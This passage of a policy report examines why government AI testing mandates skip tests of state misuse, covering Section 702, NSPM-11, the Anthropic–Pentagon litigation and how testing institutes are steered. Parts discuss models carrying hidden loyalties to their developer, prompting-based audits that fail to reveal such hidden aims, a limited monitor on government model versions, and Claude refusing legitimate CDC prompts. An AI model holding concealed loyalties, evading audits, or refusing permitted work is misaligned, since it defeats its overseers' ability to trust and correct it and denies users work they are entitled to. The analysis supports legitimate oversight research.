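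One of their cases, a dispute over industrial chlorine around the Great Lakes, shows how the rules of proof can leave research undone. Environmental campaigners and a joint US–Canadian advisory commission wanted governments to treat chlorinated chemicals as a class and presume them dangerous. Industry and federal officials insisted on judging each substance separately and on proof of harm before any restriction. There were thousands of these substances, too many for anyone to examine systematically. Lutnick's instruction to CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" could have a similar effect, and such an instruction favours incumbents whether or not anyone meant it to. Sorting messages, drafting decrees and planning troop movements are unremarkable skills, and a tester who takes them one at a time may never demonstrate the danger of a user who has all of them.

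Research on strategic ignorance fits the strong version better. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) argues, against the usual view that knowledge is power, that ignorance can help an institution, for instance by making it easier to deny liability afterwards. A minister who never commissioned a test of AI surveillance can say after a scandal that nobody had warned of the danger. Even an honest minister with no plan to abuse the technology therefore has a reason not to commission the test, so the strong version requires only a preference for not knowing.

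Many gaps in what a government knows are not clearly the result of either neglect or avoidance. Paul and Haddad's *Beyond evidence versus truthiness* (2019) describes one such gap in Austria's vaccination records. Regions either did not collect data on individuals or did not share it, which made the national vaccination programme hard to evaluate. Doctors, epidemiologists and women's groups asked for a common register, and officials replied that it would cost too much, though Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands have such systems. A register would also have exposed the programme, and the doctors working in it, to closer scrutiny. Paul and Haddad could find no intention to stay ignorant, but they did not think the gap was an accident either, and they call it "convenient uncertainty". Much of what AI testing mandates leave out may be of this kind, but the mandates' text alone cannot show whether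 it is.

American surveillance is a better documented case. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. The agencies also collected messages from Americans who were in touch with those foreigners. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government had refused to give lawmakers even a rough estimate of how many Americans this affected. Goitein works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. Senators had asked for an estimate as early as 2011. Officials first replied that producing one would violate Americans' privacy. Privacy experts rebutted that, and the Obama administration agreed to supply a figure in early 2017. The Trump administration broke that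 promise, and the Biden administration took much the same position. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, though Michigan Public (2026) reported that collection could continue until the surveillance court's current yearly authorisation expired.

This is stronger evidence than an omission, because legislators asked for a measurement and officials declined. Officials kept refusing under presidents of both parties, even after one of the reasons they gave no longer applied. They seem to have had a reason not to measure, but this does not show that the reason was sinister. Agencies may have feared that an alarming number would lead to their losing a tool they use every day for its proper purpose. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief drew on Section 702 information that the NSA had reported, according to *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026),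 by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog.

### A simple formula

A formula makes it easier to see how the weak and strong versions relate. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. For the commissioner,

value of a test = d(p·H − s·B) − c

where d is the chance that the test leads to a working safeguard and c is what the test costs. The chance that other people misuse the capability is p, and H is the harm they would do, so p·H is the expected harm from others. B is what the commissioner could gain by using the capability, and s is the chance that the safeguard would take that gain away, so s·B is the expected gain the commissioner would lose. In all four cases below, d is 0.3 and c is 1.

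| Case | p·H | s·B | Calculation | Value to the commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making pathogens | 20 | 0 | 0.3 × (20 − 0) − 1 | +5 |
| Domestic surveillance, government that would misuse it | 1 | 5 | 0.3 × (1 − 5) − 1 | −2.2 |
| Domestic surveillance, well-meaning government | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × (1 − 0) − 1 | −0.7 |
| Coup by outsiders | 10 | 0 | 0.3 × (10 − 0) − 1 | +2 |

Both governments in the surveillance rows skip the test. If the first one tested, it would lose a tool it intends to misuse. The second has no plans for misuse, but it expects too little harm from others to justify the cost. With s·B at zero, a test is worth paying for only if the expected harm from others exceeds c/d, about 3.3. An observer who sees only that the test is missing cannot tell the two governments apart, and so cannot infer bad intent.

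The two governments would react differently to a free test. Suppose a charitable foundation offered to pay for everything and supply the staff, so that c fell to zero. The well-meaning government would now value the test at +0.3 and accept it, while the other would value it at −1.2 and still refuse. A government's response to that offer would therefore reveal more about its motives than its own spending does. A government could still refuse for an innocent reason, such as the secrecy of the systems involved.

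Whether a government commissions a test depends heavily on which harms it counts. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a paper on AI for diplomacy, recommends that evaluations specify whose objectives they represent and which harms they consider. The well-meaning government in the table counts harm from spies and criminals but, like many decent governments, does not consider harm that its own officials might do to citizens. If it did, p·H would be larger and the test might well be worth running.

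The term s·B has some basis in evidence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use" of its models. The demand shows how much a government can value freedom from a supplier's restrictions, though it doesn't show that the government wanted to do anything unlawful.

The coup row is hard to reconcile with the interest explanation. A government is the victim of a coup by outsiders, so it should want to know whether a model would help a general or a chief executive carry one out, and by these numbers it should pay for the test. Yet the published British and American mandates omit coups by outsiders as well as self-coups.

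A defender of the interest explanation could reply that locating legislators and cutting their communications would help a president as much as a general, so a safeguard against one might also restrict the other. The formula can include this effect. If the government also stood to lose an s·B of 5, the coup test would still be worth +0.5, and its value would turn negative only once s·B passed about 6.7. The reply therefore works for a government with large ambitions of its own, but not for most others.

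Self-interest cannot explain why official mandates omit tests of whether a model is secretly loyal to the company that made it. Such a loyalty would threaten the government itself, and finding it would leave ministers' own powers untouched. FAI says the executive has "every incentive" to run this test, yet AISI's agenda and CAISI's founding statement both leave it out. Whatever explains this omission may also explain why some tests of the government's own misuse are missing.

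### Governments are not single actors

The formula treats a government as one person with one set of gains and losses. Real states contain legislatures, courts, inspectors and rival agencies, and some of these lose when a president gains. They can constrain an agency, as the history of Section 702 shows. For years the FBI resisted calls to disclose how often it searched the collected data for Americans' communications. Congress and the surveillance court forced it to keep count, and it recorded as many as 3.4 million searches for 2021. Goitein reports that the FBI then changed its systems so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and that the count dropped to about 200,000 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023.

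The Justice Department now audits every FBI search of this kind. PCLOB's staff found that 98.5% of those from April to November 2024 followed the rules, and they judged the programme favourably overall, though the board had no quorum to approve their report. Goitein is less impressed, because nobody counted the results of one search tool the FBI had been using, which leaves the 2024 figures incomplete. The audits also showed that searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, an increase the public could not question if nobody inside the government kept count.

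A government can therefore measure its own possible misuse and change its conduct afterwards. The pressure to begin came from the legislature and a court, as the interest explanation would predict. But much of the checking now takes place inside the executive branch, which a crude form of that explanation would rule out. Because the checking is internal, FAI also proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress.

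Another objection is that testers are civil servants with aims of their own. Some may well want to know whether a model would help a minister spy on judges, and may find a way to test this under a heading like criminal misuse. Lawson's *Political Targeting in Democracies* examines what US officials do when a leader orders them to use the state against opponents. Their behaviour seems to depend mostly on the risk to their careers, their sense of duty to the law and their attitude to the leader, which in turn depend largely on how the state selects its officials. A testing institute that hires independent-minded specialists and protects their jobs should be harder to steer than one staffed by loyalists.

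But Lawson's officials face an improper order, and a subject can be kept out of a testing programme without one. A manager who assigns a team to a year of work on cyberattacks has given a lawful and sensible instruction, so the team has nothing to refuse. In *The Loyalty Trap*, the sociologist Kucinskas draws on interviews with senior US officials from Donald Trump's first term to argue that civil-service culture steadies the state in normal times but prepares officials badly for a leader who pushes against its norms. The officials felt bound both to serve without partisanship and to carry out political directions. Testers with the same training might avoid an experiment in which their own minister is the wrongdoer, even if nobody told them to.

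### Incumbents who expect to lose

Office-holders may also want protection from the people who replace them. A minister who expects to be in opposition in three years has good reason to ask whether AI could track opposition politicians.

Governments pass freedom-of-information laws even though these laws, like tests of government misuse, make abuse of office harder. *The political origins of transparency* (Berliner, 2014) examined why more than 80 countries had passed them. Countries were more likely to pass a law when the opposition posed a credible challenge and when power had changed hands often in recent years. Incumbents who might soon lose office wanted to secure their own future access to government information. *Competing for transparency* (2015) found the same pattern in Mexico, where the more politically competitive states passed their access laws sooner. The states' staggered election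 dates allowed a comparison of several possible mechanisms, and the most support was for laws as insurance against losing access to information.

In the formula, fear of a successor raises the expected harm from others. If p·H for domestic surveillance rose from 1 to 4, the well-meaning government would value the test at +0.2 instead of −0.7 and would commission it. The government that plans to misuse surveillance would still value the test at −1.3, and would commission it only if the expected harm passed 8.3. The insurance argument is therefore most persuasive to governments that were already closest to commissioning the test. A leader who is working on entrenchment does not expect to lose power, and would see little point in protection against a successor.

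A testing institute's agenda also gives an outgoing minister less protection than a freedom-of-information law, because it is easier to undo. Repealing the law takes a vote in the legislature, which people notice, whereas a new minister can quickly rewrite the agenda.

Commissioning tests early may help, though, while the gain from misuse is still vague and no leader has come to depend on it. Forethought argues that everyone, including powerful leaders, has an interest in strong protections as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. It also suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they got the chance but would not work for years to create it. Both points also imply that the interest explanation should fit better as AI models improve, since B grows with what the models can do.

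### Testing in secret and keeping the capability

The premise that leaders gain nothing from a test is weakest when they can keep the result private. A president who hoped to use AI against opponents would want to know whether it works. Capability evaluations provide that information, which is as useful for committing the misuse as for preventing it. Tests for secret loyalties are different, because the person who planted one already knows it is there.

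If the government tests in secret and builds no safeguard, d is zero and the formula reduces to what the knowledge is worth to the commissioner, minus the cost. Intelligence agencies already face a similar choice with software flaws, which they can report to the manufacturer or keep for their own operations. Executive Order 14409 provides for 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to the Brennan Center. The order's purpose is defensive, but an agency that spends that time finding out what a model can break into also learns what it could use the model for.

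For capability tests, then, the interest explanation should predict no published results and no safeguards that bind the government, but it gives no reason to expect that the government will not run tests. The explanation fits both a government that never ran tests and one that ran them and kept the results secret. This is a weakness, because it makes the explanation harder to refute and means it does not explain much about either case.

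Secrecy is a limited way for a government to keep a capability to itself, at least with commercial models. The developer can run the same tests, and once the model is on sale, a university, a newspaper or an opposition party can too, with some technical help. A government can monopolise the knowledge only if it has models that nobody else can use, as in Forethought's scenarios of exclusive access. It has less reason to keep propensity evaluations for private use, because a leader can find out whether the system will obey by giving it an order.

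## What defence agencies and other government buyers test for

Government buyers already test for ordinary obedience, since an agency that pays for a model wants it to follow instructions. They run these tests as part of the purchase, whether or not a state testing institute is interested.

### From requirements to acceptance tests

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model to sort 10,000 intercepted messages overnight and miss no more than 2% of those an experienced analyst would flag. The agency writes that limit into the contract. When the supplier delivers the model, the agency runs an acceptance test on messages that analysts have already sorted and counts the misses. If the model misses 5%, the supplier must fix it or risk losing the sale.

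An acceptance test covers only what somebody thought to require. The official who drafts the requirements may dread a director reading a judge's mail, but will probably see preventing it as a job for lawyers and inspectors and leave it out of the specification.

A lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon has produced a rare public description of this testing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) run security tests and their own evaluations before the military approves a new version of Anthropic's model, Claude. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise the evaluation.

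A test like this could easily penalise a model for obeying the law. Suppose it has 1,000 realistic prompts, ten of which ask for something unlawful, such as a legislator's private messages without a warrant. Unless the evaluators have marked refusal as the right answer, a model that refuses those ten and completes the rest scores 99%, while a model that follows every instruction scores 100%. If the prompts include nothing unlawful, which seems more likely, both models score 100% and the buyer cannot tell them apart.

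Refusals have already caused friction with a government customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The refusals were probably a real defect, because a disease-control agency has obvious reasons to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger. But government lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly in their case against Anthropic, which suggests that a buyer might hold a refusal against the developer.

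### What NSPM-11 asks of a model

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, is voluntary for developers, but NSPM-11 affects them through their government contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

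Under NSPM-11, agencies must make sure the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines each term, and a buyer could turn each definition into a test.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | How a refused order could look to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | A failure, unless the requirements provide for refusal |
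| Robustness | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | A loss of performance, if the refusal comes in an emergency |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives | Resistance to the buyer's objectives |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action | Something to correct |

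These requirements are sensible. No army should field a model that ignores orders, and a model with a secret loyalty to its developer would fail on steerability and control. The definitions also leave room for restraint, since an inspector would need to be able to monitor a system to catch an official misusing it. But none of the four definitions distinguishes a lawful objective from an unlawful one. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, takes "steerable" to mean steerable to the commander's intent.

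NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military reason is that a supplier able to switch off a targeting system during a battle would have dangerous power. But the same restriction would also stop a supplier from switching off a system that an agency was using to track opposition politicians.

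Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for example to allow testing or an urgent operation. Commentators have mostly read the termination clause as a response to Anthropic's limits on military use. On paper, it also covers a company that helps an agency spy unlawfully, because the memorandum's policies forbid that too. However, the agency head who would have to end the contract may run the agency that wanted the spying.

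### The ban on unlawful surveillance

NSPM-11 prohibits national security agencies from using American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and prohibits developers from building it for those purposes. Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for compliance at every level of command. The memorandum addresses misuse by the state far more directly than the lists of risks that AISI and CAISI test for.

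The memorandum does not clearly specify a test for the ban. Its main passage on testing calls for measures to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems, but a model could meet all five standards while compiling a list of protesters.

Other passages would allow such a test but don't require one. AI systems must comply with applicable laws, and agencies are to pursue research on steerable and controllable AI that meets "mission requirements, including constitutional protections". The director of national intelligence and the war secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, had 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could include requests for unlawful surveillance that the model must refuse. Two presidential advisers, one on science and one on cybersecurity, review the methods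 before any publication, and some may remain classified. So the people who write and review the tests all work for the executive branch, and some of them run the agencies that would carry out the surveillance.

There are good reasons to put the duty on commanders. A model usually receives a request with little context. Searching a man's messages can be a crime without a court order, for example, and the model may have no way to check whether there is one. A wrong refusal in combat could also get soldiers killed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, notes that experts from both parties have argued for years that humans should remain accountable for military AI.

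The argument is weaker for a self-coup, in which the accountable commander may be the person giving the unlawful order. Courts can punish him afterwards, as South Korea's did, but only if the attempt fails. Horowitz himself warns that human accountability works only when the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

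Testers could supply the missing court order by writing pairs of requests that are identical except for their legal authority. In one version a judge has approved the search, and in the other the user admits that a judge turned it down. Counting the mistakes on each version would show how often the model refuses lawful work, which the Pentagon has good reason to want to know, and how often it helps with unlawful work. The test would identify a model that helps whether or not a search is authorised, though it would not catch an official who forged the paperwork.

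### The memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded President Joe Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and its associated guidance. NSM-25 had assigned most testing of frontier models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers to civilian bodies, chiefly NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Energy Department. Companies took part voluntarily.

Biden's memorandum dealt with the government's own misuse of AI through an accompanying framework, which barred national security agencies from certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights like free speech. Civilian testers would examine whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but the memorandum did not assign anyone to test whether the same model would help an intelligence officer track protesters in violation of the framework.

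The gap in testing therefore predates the current administration. Biden's officials thought carefully enough about state abuse to list forbidden uses, but they still relied on rules rather than tests to prevent it. If the government's interests explain why Trump's memorandum lacks these tests, they should also explain why Biden's does.

NSPM-11 replaces the framework with its own short ban and orders two further documents within 90 days: a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex. As Nguyen puts it, the new approach also brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract.

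Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift between the two memoranda, from putting governance first to putting speed first, whereas Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the actual policy. Horowitz seems closer to the truth on misuse by the government itself, because both presidents chose rules over tests. But the earlier rules would have been easier to test. A tester can write fifty requests to track people for attending a protest and expect the model to refuse them all. It is harder to write fifty requests for "unlawful surveillance", because much depends on what the agency's lawyers think the law allows.

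### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute that began the previous autumn did much to shape the wording of NSPM-11. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

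In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 war secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to serve without restrictions.

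Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute. Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, told Amodei "we are very close here" in an email about a draft contract.

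#### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's main argument was about democratic authority. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". A firm that can decide which military operations its software supports has power over the state, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Forethought's coup scenarios include the heads of AI companies for much the same reason.

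The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its prohibitions, but that the department would have had to phone the company for permission in real time. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

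Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". If so, the department could keep a promise to use Claude only lawfully and still do a great deal that legislators never considered. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

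The Pentagon's democratic argument would be stronger if the elected legislature had set the limits. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive branch initially decides for itself what the law allows, often in secret. Nguyen thinks the dispute left open whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress should draw the line on domestic surveillance, and he favours Congress. Anthropic's limits were a poor substitute for legislation because they existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model.

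#### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered the designation under a law aimed at the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She provisionally blocked the government's measures in March 2026 and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without a prior hearing. She also found that openly insisting on a contract term was not sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

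The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under a broader 2018 supply chain security law. It declined in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic could not alter a model already running on military systems, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department would need new versions.

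The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different definitions. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. So Anthropic has won one case but remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain because of the other. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing as of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case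 Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is mixed evidence for the interest explanation. Officials clearly valued freedom from a supplier's limits, but neither court found that the department was planning mass surveillance. The department had worked under the same restrictions for about two years, while granting Anthropic high security clearances and praising its product. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of a critic, and the appeals court thought they wanted a supplier that set no conditions. Either motive would explain their conduct even if they had no plan to spy on Americans.

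### Who tests the government's own versions

Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

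Testing the public model therefore reveals little about how the government version would respond if a minister asked for a judge's messages. A university could make that request to commercial Claude a thousand times and publish the refusal rate, but the figure might not apply to the model the minister uses. CAISI's access is tied to the release of major new models, and a version built for agencies may never be released publicly.

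The court record mentions only the department and its contractors as testers of Claude Gov. Anthropic trains the model and presumably tests it before handing it over, but in the official evaluation it only answers the department's feedback and requests. So at the point of use, the organisation that could misuse the model also decides what to test and receives the results. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to Congress and the courts as well as the executive. A legislature with its own access could run the missing tests itself.

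The department does have a strong interest in testing models for secret loyalty to their developer. Michael's memorandum warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments. Dillingham and colleagues expected the executive branch to look for this kind of loyalty.

Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why the department's own tests would fail to find such a problem. The department may have had a stronger argument than the one in the record, because its evaluations, as the court describes them, rely on prompting the model, and prompting failed to reveal the hidden aim in Dillingham and colleagues' audit experiment. The same weakness would make it hard for anyone else to find a loyalty to the president in a government model.

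### What suppliers have reason to test

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 2025 Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, though actual payments could be much lower. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) contrasts Anthropic with other model-makers, which suggests it was the only one of the four to reject the "all lawful use" standard.

The contract was the smaller part of the government's leverage. Anthropic estimated that the full designation and the associated restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors would drop Claude too. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with doubts about doing business with it. Other suppliers would learn from this that displeasing the Pentagon can cost them many times what it pays them.

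Such a supplier might consider testing whether its model would help an official spy on judges, and publishing the result. A model that helps would cause a scandal, while one that refuses may win public approval but look unreliable to a defence buyer. Katsas's reading of the 2018 law makes this worse, since a company that trains a model to refuse certain government requests is arguably shaping the product to deny a function, whatever its motives. A court might not go that far, because Anthropic had also rejected a contract term and no judge has ruled on a refusal alone. Still, a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving the test out. A test for help with biological weapons carries no such risk, because the Pentagon wants models to refuse terrorists.

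The clause against disabling or modifying systems also makes the test less useful to the supplier. A company that finds a dangerous weakness in its public model can release a corrected version the same week. If it finds that a government model will compile lists of protesters, it has to send the agency a replacement, and the agency decides whether to install it. This lowers d, the chance that the test leads to a working safeguard, in the formula for the value of a test.

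These are reasons to expect fewer tests, but they are not evidence that any company has cancelled one. Amodei, however, told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave, including how they fail, so the company had used its own evaluations to argue for restricting a government customer. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's response threatened to chill professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Government lawyers answered that Anthropic was still speaking freely and that its valuation had risen. Lin attributed this to her injunction, which had held off the penalties since March.

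## How governments control what their testing institutes examine and publish

A government can keep its AI testing institute from finding or disclosing unwelcome facts about a model by controlling the institute's remit, budget, appointments, access to models, classification rules and permission to publish. The United States provides examples of nearly all of these controls, mostly at CAISI. In 2026 alone, the office lost two people chosen as director, stopped publishing its evaluations and changed its name.

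An official who used one of these channels to avoid a test would leave more of a trace in some than in others.

| Channel | Who decides in the United States | How a refusal would show |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The commerce secretary or the president, unless Congress legislates | Only if someone had proposed the subject and made the answer public |
| Budget | Congress, starting from the president's proposal | Money for every project except one |
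| Appointments | The Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement | An account from a rejected or departing official |
| Access to models | Developers, or the buying agency for government-only versions | A complaint from testers or the developer |
| Classification | Agency heads, with the NSA director central for cyber tests | Blanked-out pages, which look the same whatever they hide |
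| Publication | The Commerce Department and White House officials | Reports that stop appearing |

### Remit

CAISI has no founding law, so a cabinet secretary can change its purpose with a press statement. Howard Lutnick did this in June 2025, when he took "Safety" out of its name. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him complaining that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" for too long. He wanted the office to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial AI secure. Lutnick openly changed the office's purpose in favour of AI developers.

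On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Within two weeks, CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Little besides the name seems to have changed, and the older name is easier to follow.

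A recent chemistry test gives a rare view of how CAISI picks a subject. Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, has had a joint research agreement with CAISI since February 2025. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the company asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The resulting test, DualChem, has 600 questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 models. They usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible dangerous use, and the balance of risk and benefit made little visible difference.

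A test of whether AI models help people concentrate power would need much the same design, because a request to sort a city's phone records or draft an emergency decree is also innocent or dangerous depending on who is asking and why. Fenkell said that Scale could repeat the exercise "across any domains that they care about", so a government that wanted such a test could easily find someone to build it.

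But the choice of chemistry doesn't show whether anyone considered another subject and rejected it. The public would learn of a refusal only if a partner, an employee or a legislator proposed a subject and then disclosed what happened. A company that hopes for more government work has little reason to do that. Fenkell would not discuss Scale's other work with the office.

British ministers have similar freedom, because AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no founding statute either. In February 2025 the Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been on the 2023 list of test areas. Freedom of speech bears more directly on power concentration, since a government trying to entrench itself may well want a model that censors its critics. Ministers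 said the change would help the institute concentrate on the most serious security risks. That explanation is believable, and nothing suggests that they planned any censorship themselves.

A statute would make it harder for a government to quietly drop risks from the list its testing institute examines. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISI into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If Congress wrote the list of risks into the law, removing one would take another vote.

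### Budget

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the office could hire.

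When a government underfunds a testing institute, it is hard to tell whether it wants to prevent a particular test or just save money. Cuts have also affected tests that the president himself ordered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of three bodies responsible for the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The administration is not targeting its cuts very carefully if they fall on an agency responsible for one of its own priority tests. CAISI's small budget is therefore weak evidence that the government is avoiding a particular subject, especially since Congress sets the final figure.

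Selective funding would be stronger evidence of government control. If CAISI asked for money for ten projects and received it for all but a test of whether models help officials track protesters, someone would have to explain why that test was left out. No such request is publicly known.

### Appointments

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. While Burns was still joining, the department picked Chris Fall instead, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell describes this as a change of plan, but an Associated Press report on ABC News says the department hired a director and fired him within days.

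Mitchell noted that Burns came from a company in open conflict with the Pentagon. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most obvious explanation for the decision, though nobody has confirmed it. No account suggests that Burns planned to test models for help with surveillance or a self-coup.

Chris Fall led CAISI for about three months. He resigned in July without giving a public reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November.

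A minister can also shape an institute's agenda by choosing its director. A director whose whole career has been in weapons or network security may never think to propose a test of the government's own conduct, in which case there would be no refusal or dispute to leak.

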